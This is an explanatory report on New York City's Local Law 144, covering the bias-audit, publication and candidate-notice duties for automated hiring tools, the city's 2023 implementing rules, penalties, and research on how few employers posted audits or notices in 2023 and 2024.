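# Notice and transparency duties under New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools

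## What the 2021 law requires employers to publish and to tell candidates

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates software that employers use to screen job applicants and employees seeking promotion. It bars employers and employment agencies from using such software in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. It also gives candidates who live in the city a right to advance notice and to some information about the data behind the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) writes the detailed rules and enforces the law.

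The bill reached the City Council on 27 February 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Council Bill Would Regulate Use of Algorithms in Hiring* (2020). Illinois had already passed a law on AI analysis of video interviews, requiring employers to tell applicants and get their consent, but New York's bill covered a much wider range of software. The Council passed it on 10 November 2021, by 38 votes to 4 according to Fortune (2021). Mayor Bill de Blasio did not veto the bill and returned it unsigned on 13 December. The New York City Administrative Code (2021) gives the date of enactment as 11 December, the day after the mayor's thirty days to act ran out. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but DCWP did not start enforcing it until that July.

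Local Law 144 places every duty on the employer or agency that uses a tool and none on the company that makes it. An employer that buys its software therefore has to obtain audit results for a product it did not build. The enacted text does not ban the sale of unaudited tools, although the New York City Council (2021) described the bill as doing so on the day of the vote.

### The tool, the audit and the impact ratio

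The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that issues a simplified output such as a score, classification or recommendation. A tool counts only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about hiring or promotion. A program that ranks résumés for a recruiter is a typical example. The law lists spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets among the tools that do not count. It also appears to exclude software for choosing whom to lay off, because it defines an employment decision as screening candidates for employment or employees for promotion.

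The Council did not define "substantially assist", which left unclear whether software meets that test when a recruiter glances at its score and then reads every résumé anyway. If it does not, the employer does not need an audit, a posting or a notice. DCWP adopted a narrow definition in its 2023 rules.

A bias audit is an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The auditor must at least test the tool for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule or procedure burdens one group more than another. The required test covers the groups that large employers report to the federal government on the EEO-1 form, which sorts workers by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. Alexandra Givens, president of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Fortune that omitting age and disability was a fault in the bill. She also said that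 a late revision had weakened the bill until it effectively required employers only to comply with the civil rights law that already bound them.

The statute contains no formula for disparate impact, but DCWP supplied one in its 2023 rules, which accompany the statute in the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021). To calculate a group's impact ratio, the auditor divides its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, and the men's is 1. Where a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

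The figure of 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule in the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under that rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. DCWP adopted the calculation but not the threshold. One sample audit in its rules covers a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 in that audit, and DCWP attached no consequence to the figure.

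So a tool cannot fail its audit under Local Law 144. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination law still applies. The law therefore relies heavily on disclosure. The Council required measurement and publication, and left any pressure to change a tool to the people who read the numbers: candidates, advocates, lawyers, and the employer itself.

At first, it was unclear what a bias audit had to measure. In June 2022, Ryan Carrier of the nonprofit ForHumanity wrote to DCWP that auditors, vendors and employers did not agree on what an audit involved and that most would therefore do the minimum. His comment appears under DCWP's *Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters* (2022). ForHumanity was offering the city its own audit criteria at the time, so it had an interest in saying this, but the statute does leave nearly all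 of the content of an audit open.

The city borrowed from the federal Uniform Guidelines and the EEO-1 report, and in 2026 the federal government moved against both. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed to end the EEO-1 report. Losing the guidelines' four-fifths rule would change little in New York City, which never adopted that threshold, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact would outlast the guidelines. The EEO-1 proposal could cause more difficulty, because the Council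 defined the audit's groups as the categories that federal law requires employers to report. If federal law stops requiring any, an employer could argue that there are no categories left to test. The text does not settle the point, though a court might well read the reference as fixed in 2021.

### The public audit summary

Section 20-871 of the Administrative Code contains the duties. Under subdivision a, an employer or employment agency must post a summary of the results of the most recent bias audit and the tool's distribution date on its website before it uses an AEDT. The audit must be no more than a year old when the employer uses the tool. This is the only disclosure that everyone can see, whether or not they have applied for a job or live in the city.

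The Council did not specify what a summary must contain. Under the statute alone, one sentence reporting that an auditor had found no significant disparity might have been enough. The Council also did not define the distribution date, which could equally mean the day a vendor released the software or the day an employer began using it. DCWP later adopted the second meaning. There is no central register, and employers need not send the audit to DCWP or anyone else, so a person who wants to compare the tools in use across the city has to check each employer's website.

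### The notices to candidates

Subdivision b sets out what employers must tell candidates who have applied for a position and employees under consideration for promotion, provided that they live in the city. A New Jersey resident who applies for a job in Manhattan has no right to notice. In *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools*, an early analysis from the employment law firm Littler Mendelson, Freedberg, Ray and Paretti advised employers to consider notifying every applicant for a New York City job, regardless of where they live.

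The employer must tell each of these people that it will use an AEDT to assess them, at least ten business days beforehand. An employer that gives notice on a Monday can first run the tool on the Monday two weeks later, if no public holiday falls in between. This is a serious constraint for much hiring software, which scores applications as they arrive. How much the rule delays an employer in practice depends on where and in what form it may give notice, and the Council specified neither. Freedberg and colleagues read the law as requiring individual notice. They could not tell whether each use of a tool needed a new notice, whether two tools needed two notices, or whether the ten days ran from sending the notice or from some acknowledgement of receipt. DCWP decided in 2023 that a standing message on a careers page is enough, which lets an employer post the notice long before anyone applies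 and then use the tool with almost no delay.

The notice must also "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation". A candidate might ask for a human to read the application, for example. But candidates have only the right to ask. The law does not require the employer to agree, answer by a deadline or explain a refusal, and it does not define an adequate alternative. This clause also mentions only "a candidate", although the notice goes to employees seeking promotion as well. Freedberg and colleagues listed most of these gaps but still summarised the law as one under which candidates can "opt out". That overstates the text, and DCWP's rules later stated explicitly that employers need not provide an alternative.

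On the same ten-day schedule, the employer must disclose the job qualifications and characteristics that the tool will use in its assessment. No other part of the law requires employers to tell candidates what the software looks for, so this disclosure is the most likely to help someone decide whether to ask for another process. Freedberg and colleagues objected that tools which learn continuously change their own criteria, so nobody can state what the criteria are at a given moment. The objection has some force for a system that finds its own patterns in video or free text, but it is weaker as a general complaint, because the Council asked only for the qualifications and characteristics and not for the weight given to each. An employer that cannot name even the traits it is screening for has a larger problem than the notice. A harder problem with the requirement is that the Council did not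 specify how detailed the disclosure must be. "Skills and experience" is arguably a list of job qualifications, but a candidate would learn almost nothing from it.

### Information about data

The remaining duty is to disclose the type of data the employer collects for the tool, the source of that data, and the employer's data retention policy. The employer can publish this information on its website or provide it within 30 days of a written request from a candidate or employee. A candidate who applies by video might learn that the tool uses a transcript of the interview, that the transcript comes from an outside vendor, and that the employer keeps it for two years.

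A candidate who sends a written request for information about the tool's data on the day the notice arrives may wait 30 days for an answer, but the employer may run the tool after ten business days, or about two weeks. An employer that meets every deadline can therefore screen and reject someone before explaining what data it used.

The employer must withhold information if disclosing it would violate local, state, or federal law or interfere with a criminal or other official investigation. The Council made no separate exception for trade secrets, so a vendor's wish for confidentiality is not enough unless a law supports it. Employers must disclose the kinds of data involved, but not the data themselves. Local Law 144 does not entitle candidates to see their score, learn why the tool gave it, or correct errors in the data the tool used.

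### Penalties and the right to sue

Section 20-872 sets a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and for every other violation on the same day. Each later violation carries a penalty of $500 to $1,500. Each day of using a tool without the required audit or summary counts as a separate violation, and so does each failure to notify a candidate or employee.

Suppose an employer screens ten candidates who live in the city and gives none of them either of the two ten-day notices. That makes 20 violations, two per candidate. For the first day, the employer can owe at most 20 × $500 = $10,000. If it does the same to ten more people on a later day, it owes another $10,000 to $30,000 (20 × $500 to 20 × $1,500).

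Penalties for audit violations, which are counted daily, are much smaller. At one violation a day, an employer that runs an unaudited tool for 30 days owes up to $500 for the first day and $14,500 to $43,500 for the other 29, however many people it screens. Missed notices to ten thousand people could cost $10 million on the first day alone. The law firm Fisher Phillips warned employers that the total has no cap. On paper, then, the law's heaviest penalties are for missed notices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Penalty Schedule* (2022) also counts notice violations daily, but the daily provision refers only to subdivision a, which covers the audit and its publication.

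DCWP turned these ranges into fixed amounts in the *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule*, a part of the Rules of the City of New York that took effect on 5 August 2022. A first violation costs $375, a second $1,350, and a third or later one $1,500. An employer that defaults by not answering the charge pays $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. If DCWP brings the 20 missed notices as one case, the sums are as follows.

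| Violation | Statutory range | Schedule | Schedule, on default |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Up to $10,000 | $7,500 | $10,000 |
| Second | $10,000 to $30,000 | $27,000 | $30,000 |
| Third or later | $10,000 to $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The schedule's amounts fit within the statute, but its definition of a "second" violation is narrower. The employer must have pleaded guilty, lost or settled a case over the same provision in the previous two years, a condition the statute doesn't impose. An employer that repeats the breach the next day, before any tribunal has ruled, would still pay $375 a violation under the schedule, or $7,500 for the 20, which is below the statutory minimum of $10,000. The schedule's definition doesn't apply where the law specifies otherwise, so the statutory minimum may prevail. Under the schedule, an employer that DCWP has never taken to a tribunal keeps paying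 the lowest penalty rate however long the breach continues.

Employers get no grace period to fix a problem and avoid the fine because the statute does not provide for one, according to the city's certification in DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022). They do get notice of the charge and a hearing. The city can seek penalties before its administrative tribunals, and its chief lawyer, the corporation counsel, can also ask a court to order compliance.

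It is less clear whether a candidate can sue. Under section 20-874, the law does not limit any right a candidate or employee has to bring a civil action, or the power of the city's Commission on Human Rights to enforce the separate Human Rights Law. That preserves existing rights without creating a new one, although Freedberg and colleagues wrote that the law gives applicants and employees a private right of action. A candidate who never received a notice would have to persuade a court that a right to sue over it exists. Discrimination law already allows a candidate to sue over a job lost because of a biased tool, however, and the impact ratios on the employer's website could serve as evidence.

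## How the city's 2023 rules and guidance changed the duties

DCWP's rules filled some of the gaps in the statute. DCWP published draft rules on 23 September 2022 and a revised draft on 23 December, and held a public hearing on each, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). It issued the final rules on 6 April 2023, as reported in the National Law Review's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* (2023). They are sections 5-300 to 5-304 of title 6 of the Rules of the City of New York. DCWP postponed enforcement first to 15 April and then to 5 July 2023. On 29 June it published answers to frequently asked questions (FAQ), *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), which settled an important point about notice.

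DCWP required far more detail in the public summary than the statute did. But it made the candidate notice much easier for employers to give and narrowed the range of tools that trigger either duty.

### What the audit summary must contain

Before using an AEDT, an employer must post the following on the employment section of its website, "in a clear and conspicuous manner":

- the date of the most recent bias audit;
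- the source of the data the auditor used, with an explanation of it;
- the number of people the tool assessed whose sex, race or ethnicity is unknown;
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for every category, including combinations such as Asian women;
- the tool's distribution date.

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the audit summary must then include the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in that category, and their selection or scoring rate. If the auditor used test data, which is any data other than records from real use of the tool, the summary must explain why and describe where the data came from.

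DCWP added some of these items late. In January 2023 BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, asked DCWP to add the number of applicants behind each scoring rate, because readers need it to judge how far they can trust a ratio. Its letter is in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection on Proposed Rules* (2023). DCWP made the change in the final rules, and its "culture fit" sample shows why this matters. Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men share the highest scoring rate in that sample, at 75%, but there are only four of them. If one more of the four had scored below the median, their rate would have been 50%.

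The US Chamber of Commerce and BSA, a software trade association, asked DCWP to have employers publish "a statement on adverse impact" instead of the rates and ratios. BSA argued that detailed figures could discourage people in less-selected groups from applying and companies from auditing thoroughly. Both effects are possible, though BSA offered no evidence of either. DCWP kept the requirement to publish the figures. Because the law sets no pass mark, a statement without them would have left readers dependent on the employer's own description of its results.

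The 2023 rules did not require employers to identify the tool, although the New York Civil Liberties Union had asked for disclosure of the vendor, the software version, the auditor and the stage of hiring at which employers used it. An employer can therefore publish a full table of ratios without naming the software that produced them, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection asks anyone who files a complaint to name it.

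The figures may also come mostly from other companies' applicants. An employer can rely on an audit of pooled data if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. DCWP confirmed in the FAQ that the companies in the pool need not have used the tool for the same type of job, so a nurse applying to a hospital could read results that come largely from retail hiring.

An employer can meet the publication duty with an active hyperlink if it clearly labels the link as leading to the bias audit results. The linked page must contain both the summary and the distribution date. A vendor's general audit page will usually lack the distribution date, so an employer that links to one should also post the date it began using the tool.

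The summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool for an employment decision. An employer that stops using the tool on 2 March 2026 can take the page down in early September. DCWP did not require anyone to keep an archive, so a rejected applicant who looks for the figures a year later may not find them.

### How notice reaches candidates

Section 5-304 lets employers choose how to give notice. For job applicants who live in the city, an employer may put the notice on the employment section of its website, in the job posting, or in a letter or email. For employees seeking promotion, it may put the notice in a written policy or procedure given to employees, in a job posting, or in a letter or email. In either case, the employer must give the notice at least ten business days before using the tool.

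DCWP had allowed employers to post notice on a website since the first draft, but it was unclear whether one notice could cover jobs not yet advertised. Mike Fetzer asked about this in an October 2022 comment on the city's page for the draft, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022). DCWP answered in the FAQ that a website notice "does not have to be position-specific". Employers can start using the tool ten business days after posting the notice, "regardless of when a specific job posted". A written policy for promotion candidates doesn't have to name a position either.

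Suppose an employer posts a general notice on its careers page on Monday 2 March 2026. It may use the tool from Monday 16 March. If it advertises a job on Tuesday 17 March and someone applies that afternoon, the software can score the application at once and the employer can reject it the same day. If the employer had instead emailed the notice to the applicant on 17 March, it would have had to wait until 31 March to use the tool.

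| Channel | Notice given | Earliest use | Wait for a person who applies on 17 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General website notice | 2 March | 16 March | None |
| Notice in the job posting | 17 March | 31 March | Ten business days |
| Individual email | 17 March | 31 March | Ten business days |

Even a notice in the job posting protects only early applicants. Someone who applies on 30 March can face the tool the next day.

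An employer that uses a general website notice waits the ten days only once, when it adopts a tool. The waiting period gives candidates no time to act. The applicant in the example would have benefited from it only by reading the careers page two weeks before the job appeared. A careful applicant can still read the notice before applying and ask for an accommodation first, but DCWP did not require employers to hold an application back while they consider a request. DCWP's approach also fits poorly with its own definition of a candidate for employment as someone who has applied for a specific position, because on 2 March there was no position and so no candidate to notify.

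Employers had pressed DCWP about hiring delays. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system that received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in its 2022 fiscal year, argued that the wait would prolong staff shortages and asked for a healthcare exemption. It repeated the request on the page for the revised draft, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023). HireVue, which sells video interviewing software, told DCWP that many employers now hire within days or hours, so New Yorkers would lose jobs to people elsewhere whom employers could screen sooner. Credo AI, an AI governance company, asked what notice could be sufficient for a tool that scores a résumé the moment it arrives.

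These objections to individual notice were reasonable, and the general website notice meets nearly all of them. ADP, a payroll and human resources company, had praised the option in October 2022 because it would let employers give notice before posting a job. But DCWP eliminated the delay by taking away the candidate's time to respond, and candidates have the least chance to ask for something different in HireVue's instant-hiring cases.

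### What the notice tells them

The notice must include the use of the tool, the job qualifications and characteristics it will assess, and instructions for making a request. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) asked DCWP to define "job qualifications and characteristics" so that candidates would learn the actual criteria and the purpose of using them, but DCWP did not define the phrase. Because a website notice need not name a position, an employer can also try to use one list for different jobs, such as accountant and warehouse worker.

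An employer could probably meet the notice requirement with three sentences on its careers page. It could say that it uses automated software to assess applicants who live in New York City, that the software considers skills, education and work experience, and that anyone who needs a reasonable accommodation can write to a given address.

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, argued that the notice might matter more than the bias audit. Her team had tested two tools that infer personality from application materials. Crystal frequently produced different profiles when it received the same résumé as a PDF and as plain text, and Humantic AI gave different profiles for the same person's résumé and LinkedIn page. An audit that only compares groups could miss this inconsistency if it affected every group equally, but a candidate who knew what the tool measured and which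 materials it used would have some basis for objecting.

Stoyanovich proposed a short, standard label that applicants would see before applying, and another after a rejection showing how they measured up against the job's requirements. DCWP adopted neither. After the first draft, it had also dropped an option to give notice in person. CDT objected that this would hurt workers without a stable address or internet access and asked for notice through several channels, but the final rules require only one.

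### Whether an employer must offer an alternative

No employer has to offer an alternative under Local Law 144, and DCWP's wording became less generous at each step:

| Text | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Statute, 2021 | Allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation |
| Final rules, April 2023 | Give instructions for requesting an alternative selection process or "a reasonable accommodation under other laws, if available" |
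| FAQ, June 2023 | Give instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation under other laws |

The final rules add that nothing in them requires an employer "to provide an alternative selection process". DCWP had included that sentence since the first draft. Fetzer asked DCWP why employers should have to explain how to request something they need not provide. The NYCLU called the result "an empty protection", because an employer would not even have to consider the request.

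Both criticisms are fair, but the weakness begins with the statute, which only gives candidates a right to request an alternative process. DCWP could have set a deadline for replies or required employers to explain refusals. A rule forcing employers to grant requests might have been harder to defend. DCWP's FAQ is harder to justify, because it omits the alternative process even though the rules require notices to explain how to request one. An employer that follows only the FAQ could post an incomplete notice.

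ADP told DCWP that employers must provide "notice and opt-out" to city residents. This is a common mistake, because an employer can refuse or ignore a request to opt out and run the tool anyway. However, disability law may separately require an employer to offer a candidate with a disability another form of assessment as a reasonable accommodation.

### What employers must post about data

The statute lets an employer either publish the details of its data or supply them on written request. DCWP's final rule requires the employer to publish them on the employment section of its website, along with instructions for requesting them in writing, and to answer any request within 30 days. If the employer withholds information on legal grounds the statute allows, it must tell the candidate why.

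DCWP joined these requirements with "and". Read literally, the rule requires employers to post all the information without waiting for a request. CDT nonetheless read the December draft as letting employers wait until somebody asked. The literal reading is also a little odd, since few people would need to request what is already on the website, and an explanation for withholding information makes sense only if the employer has not posted it. DCWP did not address the data disclosure in its FAQ.

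At a minimum, an employer must post instructions for making a request. It may withhold the details until someone requests them only under the more lenient reading, so posting everything is safer. Neither reading requires the employer to provide the information before using the tool. CDT had asked DCWP to require this where practicable, but DCWP set no such deadline. The duty to explain a refusal is a modest gain for candidates because the statute does not contain it.

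### Which tools count

All these duties depend on whether the software is an AEDT in the first place. Under DCWP's definition, an employer uses a tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion only if it does at least one of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's output and considers no other factor;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

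If none of these applies, the employer does not have to give notice or make any other disclosure. If one does, the duties apply even when the tool only screens résumés at an early stage and a person makes the final choice.

Because the rules compare a score's weight with that of each other factor, they can cover one tool and exclude another that has much more influence on the decision. Data & Society, a research institute, asked DCWP about a score that counts for 20% of a decision while eight other factors count for 10% each. That tool is an AEDT because the score outweighs each of the other factors. But if a score counts for 49% and an interview for 51%, the tool falls outside the law. The NYCLU pointed out that an employer could use two tools with equal weight and have no duties under the law for either.

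Most employers do not assign weights. ORCAA, an algorithm auditing company, wrote that hiring managers often consider a score alongside interviews and résumés without an explicit formula. BABL AI added that interview software typically shows recruiters a candidate's other information on the same screen as the score, or a click away. An employer can then say, perhaps sincerely, that the score was one consideration among many. Data & Society cited research showing that people in organisations follow algorithmic scores most of the time, even when their employers tell them to use their own judgement.

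The first draft had been slightly broader, also covering an output that an employer used to "modify" a conclusion. DCWP deleted that word in December 2022 to give the definition "greater focus". BSA welcomed the deletion. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted DCWP to go further and cover only tools that employers relied on exclusively. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the law firm Gibson Dunn, writing for an unnamed client, asked DCWP to count a score only if it weighed "substantially more" than any other criterion.

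Worker advocates argued that DCWP was rewriting the statute. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents employees, warned DCWP that employers would describe every use of a tool as part of a holistic review. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the Council's technology committee, feared that the agency was "gutting much of the original intent of this law". The statute's text better supports the advocates' position, because the Council wrote "assist or replace", and a score can substantially assist a recruiter without being the most important factor. DCWP rejected the further limits that business groups requested, but it kept the narrower December test.

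DCWP did widen another part of the definition. The December draft covered only software refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data. HireVue pointed out that a vendor could escape the law by skipping cross-validation, and DCWP removed the condition. A computer must still help choose the inputs and their importance, so a program that only counts keywords a recruiter has picked would probably remain outside the definition.

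The law also does not cover people who have not applied. DCWP stated in the FAQ that employers may use a tool to scan a résumé bank, contact potential candidates or invite applications without an audit or notice. If software searches a million online profiles and invites fifty people to apply, the employer does not have to notify the people it passed over. CDT had objected that this would leave out targeted job advertising, which can determine who hears about a vacancy. The law applies only if the job is at a New York City office at least part of the time, the job is fully remote but associated with an office in the city, or an employment agency located in the city is using the tool.

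Employers apply the three-part test themselves. BSA asked DCWP whether a company would have to produce records showing that its tool was out of scope, and said it read the draft rules as requiring none. The final rules do not require any either. The New York Staffing Association, whose members supply temporary workers, said that some software providers already claimed their products were not AEDTs, and asked that employers be allowed to rely on a provider's word. DCWP did not grant that protection, so the employer remains responsible if the provider is wrong. But an employer that decides its tool is outside the law does not have to publish that decision or report it to DCWP, and Sanford Heisler Sharp warned that violations would be difficult to uncover and even harder to prove.

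## What employers posted and what job seekers could find, 2023 to 2024

Few employers published audit summaries after DCWP began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. A month later, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had found 19 audit reports, which contain these summaries (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Fourteen came from employers and five from software vendors, which had no duty to publish anything.

*NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black, 2023), published in the trade publication Cybersecurity Law Report, reported in September 2023 that an informal search had found only five audits. The search covered the city's 20 largest employers and companies that auditors named as clients. Even with tips from lawyers and auditors, it probably missed most of the reports then online.

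| Employer | Size of the audit | Lowest impact ratio | Tool named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | 7,930 applicants | 0.83 | Yes |
| Morgan Stanley | 263,064 applications | 0.903 | Yes |
| NBCUniversal | 4.1 million applications to several employers | 0.82 | Yes |
| The Hartford | 140 and 136 applications for two jobs | 0.33 | No |
| Frito-Lay | Not stated | 0.62 | No |

The Hartford's lowest ratios came from groups of fewer than ten people, and its audit included a warning that such figures "may be volatile or meaningless". Frito-Lay reported no application numbers, although DCWP's rules require them for every category. It also left out 13 categories with fewer than ten applications each. Without a total, nobody could check whether those categories fell under the rules' 2% limit for exclusions.

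### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues then tested whether a determined job seeker could find the documents. They drew 391 employers at random from a pool of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell University graduates. The pool also included leading internship providers and the employers from the researchers' earlier search. If all 14 of those employers stayed in the pool, a random draw would pick about 11 of them (14 × 391/511). The study therefore probably overstates how often New York employers in general had posted something. It also covers mainly professional jobs, and Wright and colleagues caution that practice may differ elsewhere.

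The researchers trained 155 students for an hour to do the searches. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes. They recorded anything that might be relevant, and the researchers removed the false positives. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

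Of the 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted audit reports and 13 (3%) had posted candidate notices. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audit reports and 12 had posted notices. Eleven employers had posted both documents in a form that complied with the law as the researchers understood it. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, also emailed the employers, and their replies led to two audit reports that the searchers had missed.

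The students overwhelmingly described the search as difficult, slow and frustrating. They often ran out of time, after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit report. Some employers had put the documents in website footers, careers FAQs, drop-down menus or downloadable PDFs. Large companies often mixed them in with privacy notices, diversity reports, financial audits and pay audits. Only 31% of the documents that students flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. The figure is low partly because the students had instructions to record anything plausible, but an ordinary applicant would have had no training and no researcher to check the result.

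Wright and colleagues judged that none of the audit reports explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply. Most consisted of tables of rates and ratios with little explanation. Even with a clear report, an applicant who saw a poor ratio could not have told whether asking for a human reviewer would improve their odds, because employers do not have to publish the equivalent figures for human reviewers.

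Only three of the notices mentioned the types of data that the employer collected and used, though DCWP's rules, read literally, require every covered employer to post this. Several documents that students took for notices were statements that the employer did not use AEDTs or did not rely on them alone. An employer that does not rely on a tool alone may still be covered, because the law also applies when the tool's score counts for more than any other factor. One employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not an AEDT.

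### Two notices from 2025

The company EBG's short *Automated Employment Decision Tool (AEDT) Notice 02/28/2025* (2025) shows how little an employer may tell candidates. EBG states that it will use a tool for New York City positions to evaluate "job-relevant skills and qualifications", a phrase that would fit almost any job and any tool. It adds that a human always makes the final decision, links to an audit on the vendor's site, and refers readers to its privacy policy for details on data collection and retention.

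EBG gives an email address for accommodations but does not mention an alternative selection process. DCWP's final rules require instructions for requesting such a process, although its FAQ leaves this out. The notice is dated 28 February 2025, the same day EBG says it started using the tool. If EBG first gave notice that day, it should have waited until 14 March to use the tool.

NBCUniversal was more forthcoming about requests. Its *Notice Regarding Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2025) explains how to ask for either an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation. The notice links to the company's bias audit and gives 25 July 2022 as the date the company began using the tool. But it states only that NBCUniversal keeps data "for as long as is reasonably necessary for the use of the tool", so an applicant cannot tell whether that means a month or ten years. The law requires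 employers to disclose their retention policy but does not specify how precise they must be.

HireVue, a video interviewing company, advises customers in *What’s the NYC hiring law?* to create a dedicated web page with the audit summary, the date the assessment went live, the types and sources of data, and the retention policy. It also recommends adding the notice to job postings. An employer that followed this advice would have made its documents much easier to find than most of those in the Cornell search.

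### Null compliance

Readers cannot tell from the low counts how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides privately whether its software is an AEDT. An employer that decides the law does not apply posts nothing, and to an outsider its website looks the same as that of an employer that uses no software or one that is ignoring the law.

Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. The term describes what the public can know about an employer, and does not refer to some middle ground between obeying the law and breaking it. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, which have different legal consequences under the statute and rules:

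| Why a searcher finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no AEDT | No |
| It uses an AEDT and is unaware of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
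| It sends candidates the notice by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit summary |
| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

An example in Consumer Reports' *New Research* shows why the third case is hard to check. An employer uses AI to analyse a candidate's voice and body language, and says it gives a couple of other factors equal weight. If it does, it has no duties under the law. But the law applies if the hiring manager actually pays most attention to the AI's output, and it is unclear how anyone outside the company would find that out.

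The problem also prevents researchers from calculating a compliance rate. Compliance with the publication duty was 5% if all 267 employers advertising city jobs used covered tools, and 100% if only the 14 that posted audit reports did. The true figure could lie anywhere between, and some of the 14 may have published out of caution when they did not have to.

### Why employers did not post

Of the 26 employers that completed Wright and colleagues' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three used automated employment decision tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs to comply with the law. The researchers had sent 387 follow-up emails, so the few employers that responded may not be typical.

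Lawyers and auditors gave Fleischer-Black similar accounts. Paul White, an auditor at Resolution Economics, said several clients had put audits aside after DCWP narrowed the definition of an AEDT, because they believed people were sufficiently involved in their decisions. Jey Kumarasamy of Luminos Law thought this position was reasonable for many companies, but said recruiters often do not review the lowest-ranked applications by hand. K.C. Halm of Davis Wright Tremaine said that if a tool cuts hundreds of applications to 30 before anyone reads them, the employer has arguably relied on the tool alone to reject the rest. Halm's argument is the stronger one for those applicants, because no human judgement entered into their rejection.

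James Sherer of BakerHostetler told Fleischer-Black that some companies might have interpreted "publish" as giving the audit summary only to active candidates. This excuse is weaker because the New York City Council required employers to make the summary "publicly available on the website".

Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told the Columbia News Service for *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* that some clients had stopped using AI in hiring because of the law. They worried that this would make their candidate pools less diverse, since firms in fields such as private equity had often recruited through alumni networks and word of mouth. An employer that stops using a tool has nothing to disclose, so each such decision lowers the number of disclosures posted without breaking the law.

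Employers also had a reason to hide audits they had paid for, because a regulator or a rejected applicant could use a low impact ratio as evidence of discrimination. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body had offered employers protection for figures published under a local law. A company's lawyers might therefore conclude that a city fine was less risky than publishing an unfavourable result.

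There is some evidence that employers withheld unfavorable audits. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024. Wright and colleagues, whose study shares two authors with *Auditing Work*, report that several audit providers said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Some interviewees also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the four-fifths threshold. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the student search began. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have stopped using the tool.

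This pattern is what one would expect if employers were withholding bad results, but it does not prove that they were. The auditors spoke anonymously and did not name their clients, and no outsider has seen the missing audits.

The interviews also point to less calculated reasons for delay. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that getting data from vendors was among the biggest obstacles to compliance, because the employer had the legal duty but the vendor often had the records. Others described nondisclosure agreements that blocked access. Clients often resisted bad news, and one auditor compared their reactions to "the stages of grief", starting with the claim that they must have supplied the wrong data. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed half were female because roughly half the national population is.

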